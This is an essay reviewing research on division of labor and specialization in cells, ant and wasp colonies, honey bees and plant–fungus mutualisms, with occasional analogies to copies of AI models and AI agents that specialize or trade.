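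Other models suggest how a rough pattern could arise. In *Rapid Transition towards the Division of Labor via Evolution of Developmental Plasticity* (Gavrilets, 2010), identical cells can respond to a difference in size or position, such as being on the inside or outside of a colony. Complete specialization evolved within a million generations if the two tasks conflicted strongly and responding to the cue reduced fitness only slightly. In *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*, identical animals alternate between foraging and other tasks until returning foragers share their food. An animal fed by others has less reason to forage, so it keeps doing the other tasks, and roles emerge without any plan.

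Coordination must also bring enough benefit to justify the resources it uses. *The evolution of mechanisms to produce phenotypic heterogeneity in microorganisms* finds that coordination is more likely to replace random choice when groups are small, help is essential and signals take few resources to produce. Evidence from living organisms is scarcer. In *Losing out to improve group fitness*, Kramer and Kümmerli (2021) judged it unclear whether any real organism had specialized without accelerating returns. Cooper and colleagues propose experiments that would vary the effort of helpers and reproducers, separately and together, and measure how the group fares.

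### Identical units and unlike units

Units that already differ can gain from specializing immediately. The drug designer and the drug tester can do so because each is better at its own task. Because of comparative advantage, partners can gain even when one is better at everything. Identical units usually need accelerating returns or reciprocal gains to benefit from specializing.

Members of a group count as identical only if their circumstances are also the same. Cooper and colleagues consider a branching group of genetically identical cells in which some have three neighbors and others two. The cells with three neighbors receive more help, so they gain more from reproducing, while the others tend to become helpers. Copies of one AI model could differ in the same way if one had access to a hospital's records and another to a laboratory's robots.

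*Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams et al., 2025) tested equally capable AI agents in a simulated kitchen, where two agents learned by trial and error to deliver soups as fast as possible. Each could make whole soups, or one could fill the pot while the other fetched bowls and served. The model assumes that agents lose nothing by switching tasks, which removes one of Smith's sources of gain. It predicts specialization when the kitchen prevents the agents from working side by side. If half the work requires a pot that only one agent can use at a time, a second generalist raises the speed by only a third. Without such bottlenecks, a second generalist would double the speed, and there would be little reason to specialize.

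The results mostly fit the model's predictions. Across 3,200 kitchens, agents specialized less when the model predicted they could work in parallel, with a moderate correlation of −0.49. In a second experiment with kitchens of one fixed size, the correlation was −0.67, and the model correctly classified about 91 percent of test cases as high or low specialization. However, when the agents had more possible situations to learn, they often specialized even where generalists would have been faster in theory, probably because specialized roles were easier to learn. Finding specialists in a team of AI agents is therefore not enough to show that specialization is the most productive arrangement.

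Specialization can also create differences in talent. In Smith's next chapter, *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, a philosopher and a street porter are much alike until they are six or eight years old, and come to differ mainly because of their occupations. Smith adds that such differences are useful only if people can exchange what they produce. A mastiff is strong and a greyhound is fast, but neither benefits from the other's talent because dogs do not trade.

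Human specialists can trade without sharing an employer. The laborer's woollen coat in Smith's example requires shepherds, dyers, spinners, weavers, merchants and sailors, most of whom never work in the same place.

The helpers in the ring, however, give up reproducing only because they share the reproducers' genes. A separately owned AI system would have no such reason to work without payment, but its owner could accept payment. The drug designer's laboratory can pay the tester's laboratory out of their joint gain, whereas a reproducing cell cannot transfer part of its ability to divide.

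## Why larger bodies and colonies have more kinds of parts

The models of specialization above compare groups of the same size. In nature, size varies enormously, and larger groups tend to have more kinds of members. The human body has about 100 trillion cells of more than 200 types, while a colony of the green alga *Volvox* is about ten billion times smaller and has only two, as Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, point out. Biologists call this pattern the size-complexity rule: bodies with more cells have more cell types, and colonies with more members have more castes. (A caste is a set of colony members with its own body form and role, such as queens or soldiers.)

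In *The Size-Complexity Rule*, the biologist John Tyler Bonner (2004) finds that the rule holds across the whole range of life, from tiny organisms to large animals, plants and societies, though he calls it rougher than other rules about size. He also argues that an organism has to become more complex when it evolves a larger body, but can become more complex without getting larger.

### Why numbers would favor specialists

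Larger bodies and colonies have more tasks to perform. A single cell takes in oxygen through its surface, but a large animal needs blood, vessels and a heart to supply the cells deep inside it. A colony of a million ants may similarly have to organize the transport of food and waste, while a colony of thirty has little need to.

Larger groups can also hold a steadier ratio of specialists. Suppose a group does best when 5 percent of its members are guards. That means 50 guards in a group of 1,000 but half a guard in a group of 10, so the smaller group must have either no guard or twice as many as it needs. It would do better if one member stood guard half the time, but that member would no longer be a full specialist.

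Chance makes the small group's problem worse. If each member independently becomes a guard with a probability of 5 percent, a group of 10 has no guard about 60 percent of the time. A group of 1,000 has between 37 and 63 guards about 95 percent of the time. If n members each take a role with probability p, the standard deviation of the number of specialists, as a fraction of the target np, is √((1 − p)/(np)). This is 138 percent for the group of 10 and 14 percent for the group of 1,000, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many members. A death also matters less in a large group, which still has 49 guards after losing one of 50, than in a small group that loses its only guard.

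A larger colony can more easily keep the right ratio of specialists, but how much this helps depends on how hard it is to change roles. An adult ant cannot grow a soldier's jaws, so its colony has to wait for new soldiers to develop. Copies of one AI model could take over one another's jobs almost at once, so a small group of them would have less trouble keeping the right ratio than a small ant colony does.

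In 1999, Andrew Bourke proposed a further reason why larger insect colonies have more specialized workers. *Colony Size Evolution and the Origin of Eusociality in Corbiculate Bees* (Rodriguez-Serrano et al., 2012) summarizes it. A worker in a colony of ten has a fair chance of replacing the queen if she dies, but in a colony of ten thousand that chance is tiny. Workers in larger colonies also do more to stop one another from reproducing. A worker that will probably never reproduce loses little by giving up the ability, so selection favors bodies built for helping. *Colony size predicts division of labour in attine ants* (Ferguson-Gow, Sumner et al., 2014), which Bourke co-wrote, argues that specialization then lets colonies grow larger still, which would make colony size and specialization causes of each other.

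### Cell types in bodies of different sizes

Bell and Mooers (1997), in *Size and complexity among multicellular organisms*, estimated the number of cell types in a wide range of species. They found that it rises with body size, independently of how the species are related, and interpreted the increase as a greater division of labor in larger bodies. The number of species in an ecological community also rises with the community's size, but they found that cell types increase more slowly with body size. They argue that this is because one specialized cell is nearly useless in a large body, where all the other cells must share what it makes.

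Fisher and colleagues measured this slow increase in 126 species. They fitted the equation y = aMᵇ, where y is the number of cell types, M is the number of cells and a is a constant. If cell types increased in proportion to cells, b would be 1. They estimated b to be 0.11, so an organism with a thousand times as many cells has only about twice as many cell types.

The link is weaker among large organisms. Below about 63,000 cells, b is 0.21 and cell number accounts for 61 percent of the variation in the number of cell types. Above that size, b falls to 0.07 and cell number accounts for only 15 percent. One fern has just five cell types, far fewer than other land species of its size. Land species also have more cell types than aquatic species, with an average of 25 compared with eight, and a difference remains after controlling for cell number. One possible reason is that land organisms need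 stems or skeletons to hold themselves up, while water supports aquatic ones.

Semrau (2022), in *Why isn’t each cell its own cell type?*, explains the slow increase by diminishing returns. The first muscle cells let an animal move, while a later variety of muscle cell only makes it move somewhat better. In Semrau's model, the benefit and the cost of a new cell type both grow with the number of cells, N, but each type that already exists cuts the benefit of the next one by a constant factor. New types stop evolving when the benefit no longer exceeds the cost. The number of types, K, is then

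K = A + B log₁₀ N

where A and B are constants. In one version of the fit, B is about 1.3, so a body with ten times as many cells has one or two more cell types.

This formula fits the data about as well as the two slopes that Fisher and colleagues used, but it can be far off for a particular species. With the fitted constants, it gives about 18 cell types for a body of 100 trillion cells, while humans have 200 or more. The human count is uncertain. Biologists have mostly distinguished cell types by appearance, but a survey of gene activity in 24 human tissues found more than 400. Both papers argue that better counts would probably raise the numbers across species without changing the overall pattern.

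A more serious difficulty is that body size and the number of cell types are correlated across the major groups of animals but not among close relatives, as McCarthy and Enquist report in *Organismal size, metabolism and the evolution of complexity in metazoans*. A vertebrate has more cell types than a sponge, but a large species need not have more than its smaller relatives. Differences in ancestry may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of size.

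### Worker castes in ants

Even a reliable correlation would not show whether size causes specialization. Ants are a good group for testing this because they share one ancestor and their species have between one and four worker castes. Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues collected data on 794 species for *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants* (2024), although few species had complete data.

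They counted only physical castes, which an ant enters during development and cannot leave. To separate castes, they looked at how body proportions change as workers get bigger. Workers in a species form one caste if they all follow the same pattern or hardly differ in size. The species has more than one caste if, for example, the heads of the largest workers follow a different pattern from those of the rest. Where nobody had published such measurements, the researchers relied on counts in the literature.

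Among the 436 species with data on both traits, those with larger colonies had more worker castes, with an estimated increase of about 19 percent for each tenfold increase in colony size. However, their queens also tend to mate with more males, and species whose queens have more mates tend to have more castes. The number of mates could affect the number of castes by changing how closely the workers are related and how much they conflict. The researchers therefore used three methods to work out what caused what, each of which treated species as having either one worker caste or several.

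Phylogenetic path analysis compares alternative diagrams of cause and effect while allowing for shared ancestry. The researchers tested four diagrams on 94 species, and the data supported only the one in which colony size directly affects castes and mating does not. When they sorted species into broad mating categories instead of using the number of mates, the best diagram also included an effect of mating, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

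Transition rate analysis estimates how often lineages switched from one state to another. The researchers called a colony large if it had more than the median of 300 workers. Across the 436 species, they inferred that multiple castes evolved only in lineages with large colonies. The Bayes factor for the two traits evolving together was about 21, and anything above 10 counts as very strong evidence. They found no such link between castes and the number of mates.

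The researchers also reconstructed ancestral colony sizes. Ancestors of species that evolved multiple castes had about 1,025 workers per colony, compared with about 282 for ancestors of species that kept one. The 95 percent intervals are wide, at 137 to 9,065 workers and 40 to 1,591 workers respectively. They overlap a great deal, but in more than 99 percent of the model's samples, the ancestors of species with multiple castes had the larger colonies.

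Together, these methods provide good evidence that large colonies came first, though all of them infer the past from living species. The ant family tree is also poorly known below the genus level, so the researchers repeated their analyses on different versions of the tree and reached the same conclusions.

Their results for worker size were mixed. They measured the heads of 1,064 workers from 152 species and found that workers vary more in size in species with larger colonies. Path analysis supported three causal diagrams about equally well. In two, larger colonies led to more variation, and in the third, more variation led to larger colonies. Among species with a single worker caste, the evidence favored variation in size coming before large colonies. Some specialization may therefore help colonies grow, as Bourke's feedback would suggest.

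### Queens, workers and fungus farmers

Division of labor between queens and workers also increases with colony size. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classifies 546 ant species by their workers' physical ability to reproduce. In 42 percent of species, workers are completely sterile. In another 47 percent, they can produce only sons, which develop from unfertilized eggs, and in the remaining 11 percent they can also produce daughters.

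Transition rate analysis of 124 species indicated that workers in large colonies more often lost the ability to mate. Path analysis of 44 species suggested that larger colonies favored this loss and that the loss also favored larger colonies. But colony size had no detectable effect on whether workers became completely sterile.

Turner and colleagues also compared the head widths of queens and workers. In one driver ant species, the queen's head is seven times as wide as the smallest worker's, which implies a body about 350 times as large. Path analysis and transition rates both supported the view that larger colonies led to greater differences in size, though each analysis used fewer than 50 species. Turner and colleagues describe their conclusions as robust to all three methods, which is too strong, because in their reconstructions of ancestors the link with colony size was not statistically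 significant for either worker reproduction or body size.

Ant lineages also often lost their specialization. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete worker sterility evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times. Large size differences between queens and workers evolved about nine times and disappeared about eight times.

Ferguson-Gow and colleagues studied the attine ants, which grow fungus for food. Their colonies range from 16 workers to about six million. Species with larger colonies had more variation in worker size, even after the researchers accounted for temperature and rainfall. Colony size was less strongly linked to the difference between queens and workers, and that link disappeared once the analysis included variation among the workers.

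Only 19 species had enough data for these models, and they cluster by how they farm. The leafcutters, which feed their fungus on fresh leaves, have the largest colonies and the most varied workers. Ferguson-Gow and colleagues suggest that new ways of farming allowed colonies to grow and that growth then favored specialization, but their data cannot establish that order.

### Large groups that did not diversify

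In the data of Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 76 percent of ant species have only one worker caste. Even if every species with several castes had above-average colonies, about half of the species with large colonies would still have just one caste. Large colonies seem to allow extra worker castes but not require them, so Bonner's claim that growth requires complexity is too strong if castes are the measure.

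Bees and wasps are harder to explain. A honeybee colony can have tens of thousands of workers, but they all belong to one physical caste. Among bees, only some stingless species are known to have a second worker caste, soldiers that are just 30 percent heavier than the foragers. In one leafcutter ant species, the largest workers can weigh 60 times as much as the smallest. Flight may limit how much the bodies of winged workers can vary, or a powerful sting may make soldiers unnecessary, but too few lineages exist to test these ideas well. Honeybee workers do divide labor, by changing jobs as they age, but a count of body types doesn't include this kind of specialization.

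Other measures of complexity also don't correlate with colony size. Rock and Wills (2025), in *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate ‘complexity space’*, examined 64 species of attine ants, using a newer and broader definition of the group. For each species, they counted the distinct forms (males, queens and each type of worker), then measured how much the forms differ in head shape and how evenly those differences are spread. The number of forms rose with colony size, but the other two measures did not correlate with it. Some species with one type of worker had greater differences in head shape than nearly all the species with two. However, Rock and Wills removed size differences before comparing shapes, which left out the most obvious difference among ant workers.

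### Groups that have already joined

The size-complexity rule applies to groups that have already formed. In Bourke's account of a major transition, growth and specialization come in the last stage, when an established group becomes more complex. They may help complete a merger, because specialized members are less able to live alone, but they do not explain why the members joined.

The history of ants fits this order. Turner and colleagues estimate a 78 percent probability that workers in the common ancestor of all ants did not reproduce while a queen was present, though they probably still could. Reproduction was therefore probably already the queen's job before many lineages evolved sterile workers or several worker castes. Boomsma goes further than Bourke, arguing that colonies with physical castes never descended from looser societies. On that view, a loose society could grow and specialize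 indefinitely without becoming a superorganism.

If the rule extends to AI, a large merged agent should contain more kinds of specialized parts than a small one, though perhaps not many more, since the number of cell types grows slowly with body size. The rule gives no reason to expect the separate drug designer and drug tester to merge. The studies compare large bodies and colonies with small ones, not merged groups with independent specialists that trade.

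## Output per member as insect colonies grow

Larger insect colonies tend to have more castes, but their members don't necessarily contribute more each. In 1964 the entomologist Charles Michener compared output with colony size in 18 species of ants, bees and wasps. He measured output mostly by the eggs, larvae and pupae in the nest. Larger colonies had a higher total output in every species, but output per female fell in all but two.

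Biologists call this decline in output per member Michener's paradox. If a female raises the most offspring by working alone, natural selection should favor living alone, yet some ants and bees live in colonies of many thousands. A general decline would also count against the second premise of the argument for merger, that the gain from joining keeps growing with size.

### Total, average and marginal output

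Suppose that successful nests of an invented wasp produce the following numbers of brood.

| Females in the nest | Total output | Average output | Marginal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | 4 |

Average output, or per-capita productivity, is total output divided by the number of females. Marginal output is what the last female to join adds. The average falls whenever a newcomer adds less than the existing average. Here the fourth female adds 4 brood to a nest that averaged 8 per female and lowers the average to 7.

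The table leaves out nests that fail. Suppose a lone female's nest has a 30 percent chance of surviving, while a nest of four has a 60 percent chance. A lone female can then expect 10 × 0.3 = 3 surviving brood, and each of the four can expect 7 × 0.6 = 4.2. Females in the group do better on average, even though each raises fewer brood when the nest survives.

A nest's chance of survival also affects marginal output. If a nest of three has a 50 percent chance of surviving, its expected total output is 12, and a fourth female raises this to 16.8. The 4.8 she adds is more than the 3 she could expect alone, because she also protects brood that the others raised. Whether she herself benefits depends on how many of the survivors are her own offspring or her relatives'.

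However, a shared nest concentrates risk. If nests fail independently, the chance that four lone females all lose their nests is 24 percent, compared with 40 percent for the group of four. Field and Toyoizumi (2019), in *The evolution of eusociality*, isolate this effect with an example in which sharing a nest doesn't change average output. A mother has two daughters, and predators destroy half of all nests. The chance that neither daughter reproduces is 50 percent if they share a nest and 25 percent if they nest separately.

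### Does output per member really fall?

Much of the decline Michener found may come from how he measured output. Jeanne, Loope and colleagues (2022) point out in *Five decades of misunderstanding in the social Hymenoptera* that most of his data came from nests collected only once, at different stages of development. A young colony puts nearly all its work into raising brood, while an older one also feeds adult males and future queens, and a brood count misses that work.

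In one example, each worker brings home enough food to raise two young or maintain two adults. A colony of 50 workers raises 100 brood, or 2 per worker. A colony of 200 workers raises 350 brood and feeds 50 adult males and future queens. It raises only 1.75 brood per worker, but each worker brings home as much food as in the smaller colony. Counting brood also ignores differences in size. In 28 data sets that recorded both the number and the weight of brood, larger colonies looked better by weight than by number in 26.

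Jeanne and colleagues then combined later studies that avoided more of these problems. Their main analysis used 109 estimates from 49 species and assumed that output is proportional to Nᵝ, where N is the number of colony members. If β is 1, output per member stays the same as the colony grows. They estimated β to be 0.95, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. At β = 0.95, doubling a colony would reduce output per member by about 3 percent. For the groups of species with large colonies, the estimate was 0.99, with a 95 percent interval from 0.89 to 1.10.

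A second analysis compared lone females with groups in species that form small colonies. Among paper wasps that start nests without a swarm of workers, output per female was clearly lower in groups. Sweat bees showed a similar tendency, but the evidence was weaker.

These results weaken Michener's paradox but give little support to the second premise of the merger argument. If output per member is constant, a colony of 1,000 produces no more than two colonies of 500. The larger colony might still survive better, but the analyses could not test this because they excluded failed colonies to isolate how efficiently the successful ones worked. Results also varied widely among species, and few of the original studies set out to measure efficiency, so Jeanne and colleagues do not consider the question settled.

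Field and Toyoizumi had earlier judged that total output often rises in a straight line in small societies but more commonly levels off in large ones. They relied partly on Michener and on a study of ants with small colonies. When Jeanne and colleagues reanalyzed data from the ant study, excluding queenless colonies, the estimated return to colony size rose in nine of 11 data sets. The later meta-analysis is therefore better evidence on this point, though it doesn't rule out leveling off in particular species.

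### Paper wasps, acorn ants and honey bees

The paper wasp *Polistes dominula* is one species in which each extra member seems to add less than the last. In spring, several females often share a nest, where one lays most of the eggs and the others help. Grinsted and Field (2018), in *Predictors of nest growth*, studied 65 nests of two to 12 females in southern Spain, counting the cells twice, about a month apart, before any workers had emerged. Faster-growing nests also contained more developed brood when the first workers matured, so growth was a reasonable measure of output at this stage.

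The statistical model predicts that adding a third female to a two-female nest speeds up its growth by about 23 percent. An eleventh female speeds growth by less than 1 percent, and a twelfth slows it slightly. The same figures imply that two females add about 0.5 cells a day and ten add about 1.1, so total output roughly doubles while output per female falls by more than half.

The point at which growth stops is uncertain, because only eight nests had more than eight females and the evidence for a curve rather than a straight line was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). Still, the result fits this population, where groups rarely exceed ten females. A female who would add almost nothing to a large nest can join a smaller one or start her own. More than 90 percent of nests founded by a single female fail, which helps explain why most females join a group.

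Acorn ants live in colonies of up to about 200 workers, often inside a single hollow acorn. For *Sexual Offspring Production by Acorn Ant Temnothorax crassispinus Colonies* (2024), Rolski, Gruszka and colleagues kept colonies in artificial nests of three sizes for three months and analyzed the 39 that settled successfully. Larger colonies invested more in new queens and males. Output per worker, counting new workers as part of the output, had no statistically significant relationship with colony size.

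This is weak evidence that output per worker stays constant. The correlation was negative in all three groups of nests, between −0.36 and −0.52. Rolski and colleagues calculated that even a fairly strong correlation of 0.5 would have had only a 28 to 58 percent chance of reaching significance, depending on the group, so they could easily have missed a real decline.

In honey bees, by contrast, output per member may rise with colony size. Kordić Evans, Clouston and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Honey Bee Colony Strength on Foraging Productivity*, weighed hives during two almond blooms in California and two tree blooms in Italy, and measured colony size by the number of frames covered with bees. Colonies above the median size gained 1.2 to 2.6 times as much weight per frame as the others. In three of the four studies, the gains leveled off among the largest colonies.

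The evidence for increasing returns is less consistent than those ratios suggest. With all colonies included, the link between size and weight gain per frame was statistically significant only in the 2024 almond study. In both Italian studies, which had only ten colonies before any exclusions, it became significant after the researchers excluded two colonies with new queens. Some of the researchers work for BeeHero, which developed the hive scales. The team also describes the meta-analysis as finding the opposite of Michener's decline, but it found roughly constant output per member.

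### Why output per member falls or holds steady

Grinsted and Field think reduced effort may explain the decline in output per member in the wasps they studied. Earlier studies found that a female of a given rank usually works less hard in a larger group. Newcomers appear to work harder than the helpers already there, so those helpers probably slow down when newcomers arrive. Fights that escalate more in large groups might also take time away from building.

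A queen's limited egg-laying is an unlikely cause in this species. Queens lay about 2.5 eggs a day on average, while even the fastest-growing nest added only 1.6 cells a day. Egg-laying limits may matter more in fire ants. In one laboratory experiment that Jeanne and colleagues review, small colonies produced 50 percent more brood per worker than colonies four times as large. But every colony had one queen, so the workers in large colonies may have had too few eggs to tend. If so, the result would not be evidence of decreasing returns to scale, because testing for those requires increasing queens in proportion to workers.

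Workers in larger colonies may also have to search farther for food or crowd around the brood, and more of them may sit idle in reserve. Members may fight over who gets to reproduce. Jeanne and colleagues suspect that such conflict explains why declines appear mainly in small societies, where most females could become breeders. Workers in very large colonies have little chance of breeding, so they have less reason to fight over it.

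Better defense can offset these losses. When two bees share a nest, one can guard the entrance while the other collects food. This saves so much time that the pair may forage more than twice as much as a lone bee. A group can also finish raising the young of a helper that dies, whereas a lone mother's young usually die with her. In some small bees that nest in hollow stems, output per female peaks at two or a few females and then levels off or falls, perhaps because the stem gets crowded.

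Some tasks go faster in large groups because workers wait less for one another. In the wasp *Polybia occidentalis*, some workers fetch water and wood pulp and hand them to others who build. Colonies averaging 512 adults needed 57 percent as much time as colonies averaging 32 to do a standard amount of building. Most of the reduction came from shorter waits at the nest. Time spent on tasks that involved a handover fell by 45 percent, while time spent fetching the materials fell by 11 percent.

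Larger groups also have a steadier food supply. Suppose each forager brings home 10 units of food a day on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the foragers' hauls are independent, the average haul per forager in a group of 25 has a standard deviation of 1. The average is no higher, but the brood are less likely to go hungry on a bad day.

Lower energy use per member may help too. In mammals and birds, resting energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of body mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about eight times as much energy. *An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (Harrison, Biewener and colleagues, 2022) notes that researchers have often found a similar pattern in whole insect colonies.

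Explanations based on a body's shape or blood supply can't account for the lower energy use per head in larger colonies, because an ant's access to food and oxygen in the laboratory does not depend on the size of its colony. Harrison and colleagues list division of labor as one possible cause. However, low energy use isn't always a sign of efficiency, since a colony with many idle workers would also use less energy per head.

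### Why early helpers compound

Most of these studies measure how output changes with the number of workers. To understand how helping first evolved, biologists also need to know what happens when a larger share of daughters stays to help. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* (Di Pietro, Oliveira and Wenseleers, 2025) tested this in another paper wasp, *Polistes gallicus*. (In eusocial species, generations overlap and some members forgo breeding to help raise others' young.) *P. gallicus* queens and workers do not differ in body form, so their colonies are a plausible model for early insect societies.

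The researchers collected 20 nests near Barcelona in the summer of 2022, each founded by one female. They randomly assigned the nests to three groups, in which they removed none, about a quarter, or about half of the workers as they emerged. Removing workers simulated daughters leaving instead of helping. They stopped removing workers when a colony's first male appeared, which marked the switch from producing workers to producing males and future queens. They collected and counted all later offspring.

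The analysis included only the twelve nests, four in each group, that survived to produce males and future queens. The other eight failed early, with no detectable difference among the groups. The surviving colonies switched to reproduction at about the same point in the season whether or not they had lost workers, so colonies with few workers did not compensate by growing for longer.

A colony's output of males and future queens was roughly proportional to the total number of workers it produced over the season, so output per worker did not depend on colony size. But output was convex in the share of daughters that stayed, meaning that it rose faster and faster as that share increased.

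Both can be true because early workers help raise more workers. Di Pietro and colleagues estimate that each worker, like the founding female, adds 0.094 new wasps a day, and that a worker lives about 19.2 days. An average worker helps produce 0.094 × 19.2 = 1.8 wasps in her lifetime. Before the switch, all of these are daughters. If they all stay, each worker leads to 1.8 more workers, and the workforce multiplies. If half stay, each worker leads to only 0.9, not quite enough to replace her, so the workforce grows slowly, and only because the founding female keeps adding daughters.

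Their equation for the first part of the season is

W′ = bp(W + 1) − μW

where W is the number of workers, W′ is its rate of change, b is the 0.094 new wasps per adult per day, p is the share of daughters that stay and μ is the workers' daily death rate. The 1 stands for the founding female. With the estimated values, the equation gives the following results for the switch on day 69 and the four weeks after it.

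| Share of daughters that stay | Workers at the switch | Offspring after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 | 6 |
| 75 percent | 10 | 16 |
| 100 percent | 38 | 55 |

Doubling the share that stays multiplies the number of later offspring by about nine, even though no worker gets better at her job. The growth compounds, like savings at a fixed interest rate. Twelve nests from one population are a small sample, but the pattern follows from simple assumptions about births and deaths.

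"Increasing returns to scale," the phrase in the title, usually refers to increasing all inputs in proportion, but Di Pietro and colleagues increased only the share of daughters that stayed. Their result explains how a colony can benefit from keeping early helpers, but it does not imply that two established colonies would produce more by joining.

The experiment also did not measure what the removed wasps could have achieved elsewhere. In a genetic model that Di Pietro and colleagues used to compare helping with breeding, a gene that makes early daughters stay can spread even if helpers are no better at raising young than lone mothers. At the productivity measured in these wasps, the gene spreads only if queens mate with one male, which makes helpers closely related to the young they raise. With higher productivity, it could spread even if queens mated with several males.

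The model also assumes an annual life cycle in which daughters that leave do not breed until the following year, while those that stay can work at once. If daughters that left could found productive nests in the same season, their families would compound too, and staying would have less of an advantage.

### Colonies with many fathers

Close kinship may have helped insect societies start, but some established societies have evolved away from it. Honey bee queens mate with an average of 12 males, according to *Characterization of the Active Microbiotas Associated with Honey Bees*, so a colony's workers include many half sisters. In 2007 Heather Mattila and Thomas Seeley reported that genetically diverse honey bee colonies outperformed uniform ones. Other studies have linked diversity to greater stability, higher productivity, and less harm from disease and parasites.

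Part of the benefit may come from division of labor. *Declining genetic diversity of European honeybees along the twentieth century* explains that only workers descended from some of the fathers take on certain tasks, such as defending the hive or keeping it free of disease. A count of physical castes does not include this specialization. A colony with fewer fathers may have too few of these specialized workers, or may have to leave the tasks to less specialized ones.

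*Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* found that diversity can improve output in ants as well. A colony can become diverse if its queen mates several times or if it has several queens. But additional matings take energy and expose a queen to predators and disease, while having several queens makes workers less closely related and may lead to conflict among them.

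The best amount of diversity is less clear. Hagan and Delaplane (2020), in *How Many Mates Are Enough?*, note that earlier honey bee studies compared only a narrow range of mate numbers. They artificially inseminated queens with semen from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 males and tracked their colonies' honey, pollen, brood and parasitic mites. Testing six levels, rather than just comparing one father with many, can show whether each additional father adds less than the one before.

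A colony benefits separately from having more workers and from having more varied workers. A thousand copies of one AI model would at first have only the advantage of numbers.

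## Trade without fusion in mutualisms between species

Organisms of different species also divide work, and they usually remain separate organisms. Woolly bats, for example, roost inside a pitcher plant. The plant hides the bats, and their droppings supply it with nitrogen. Biologists call this a mutualism, an interaction between members of different species that benefits both.

In *Mutualism and division of labour*, Fewell and Bronstein (2025) describe mutualism as two-way outsourcing. Each species gets from the other something it provides for itself badly or not at all, usually food, protection or transport. Insects carry pollen for plants that feed them nectar, and ants defend plants that feed them. The partners perform different tasks and depend on each other's output, so a mutualism is a division of labor between separate individuals.

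Outsourcing doesn't always benefit both sides. Some snapping shrimp live in colonies inside sponges and defend their hosts. A sponge benefits where there are predatory sea stars, but elsewhere the shrimp may do nothing for it or slow its growth.

### How mutualisms differ from colonies and bodies

| | Mutualism | Insect colony | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | Partners belong to different species | Members are usually close relatives | Cells are usually genetically identical |
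| Reproduction | Each partner reproduces | Queens do most or all of it | Only egg and sperm cells start new bodies |
| Origin of differences | Mostly before the partners met | Mostly within the group | Within the group |
| Replacing a partner | Ranges from easy to impossible | The colony can raise new workers | The body can grow new cells, but a cell cannot join another body |

When partners are unrelated, each needs something in return for its work. For example, an ant that guards a plant has no relatives among the plant's seeds, so natural selection favors guarding only if the ant's colony benefits.

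Partners in a mutualism usually differed before they met. Such existing differences are one of the three routes to specialization, and Cooper and colleagues expect it to be widespread between species. Mutualists are almost always distant relatives, probably because close relatives would have the same abilities and so little to offer each other. Specialization can therefore go further in a mutualism than in any insect colony. Fewell and Bronstein suggest that it may even exceed the differences among a body's tissues, because the partners can have entirely different metabolisms. High specialization among parts is therefore not evidence that they have merged.

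Some partners can do without each other. Most plants that ants defend, for example, also have thorns, spines or toxins. Termites, by contrast, cannot digest wood without the microbes in their guts, and the microbes depend on the termites for shelter.

### Biological markets

In 1994 Ronald Noë and Peter Hammerstein proposed that supply and demand affect the terms of cooperation when organisms can choose among partners. In biological market theory, as this idea is known, a plant chooses a partner if it sends more sugar to one fungus than to another. Words like "choice" and "trade" do not imply that a plant or a fungus thinks. In *How do biological markets compare to the markets of economics?* (2016), Noë likens the underground exchange between plants and microbes to companies trading goods.

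The best-studied market is between plants and arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi, which live partly inside plant roots and spread fine threads through the soil. About 70 percent of plant species have such partners. The plants supply carbon as sugars and fats, and the fungi supply phosphorus and other nutrients. *Carbon–phosphorus exchange rate constrains density–speed trade-off in arbuscular mycorrhizal fungal growth* (Bisot, Oyarte Galvez and colleagues, 2026) reports that plants give the fungi an average of 6 percent of the carbon they capture. In return, the plants in some cases get up to 80 percent of their phosphorus.

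The exchange rate is the amount of carbon that a fungus receives for each unit of phosphorus. Suppose one fungus supplies a unit of phosphorus for 10 units of carbon and another supplies it for 15. A plant with 30 units of carbon to trade gets three units of phosphorus from the first fungus but only two from the second. The first fungus may also be connected to a neighboring plant that gives 12 units of carbon for each unit of phosphorus. It would then get more carbon by sending its phosphorus there, so both plants and fungi can face competition.

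Scarcity should also affect the terms of trade. In *Mechanisms of cooperation in the plants-arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi-bacteria continuum*, Duan, Jin and colleagues (2025) explain that plants short of phosphorus activate genes that help fungi colonize their roots, while plants with plenty hinder colonization and send the fungi less carbon. In *Mycorrhizal Fungi Respond to Resource Inequality by Moving Phosphorus*, Whiteside, Werner and colleagues (2019) found that fungi carry phosphorus from rich patches to poor ones, where market theory predicts they will get more carbon for it.

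### Do plants and fungi reward good partners?

In 2011 Toby Kiers and colleagues tested whether plants and fungi reward each other by varying how much each contributed and tracking what each received. Plants sent more carbohydrates to the fungi that supplied the most nutrients, and fungi increased their supply only to roots that provided more carbohydrates. Alastair Fitter, a biologist who was not involved, told The Scientist that the result contradicted the widely accepted view that the plant controls the partnership. Discover contrasted this partnership with the one between plants and rhizobia, bacteria that supply nitrogen. A plant can starve unproductive rhizobia of oxygen, and the rhizobia cannot retaliate.

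In later work, Duan and colleagues note that many experiments do not fit market theory and that fungi of little value to a plant can persist. Some plants without chlorophyll live on carbon that fungi obtained from other plants. A rival explanation, the surplus carbon hypothesis, is that plants may release carbon they cannot use. A plant that gives away only its surplus loses little by feeding a poor partner, so it has less reason to choose between partners.

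Plants might also respond to nutrients rather than to partners. *Digging Deeper* describes an experiment on pines and a different group of root fungi. Root tips that contained more nitrogen received more carbon, whether or not a fungus lived on them. Such a response could still reward good fungi without the plant recognizing its partners, because roots with good fungi would usually contain more nutrients.

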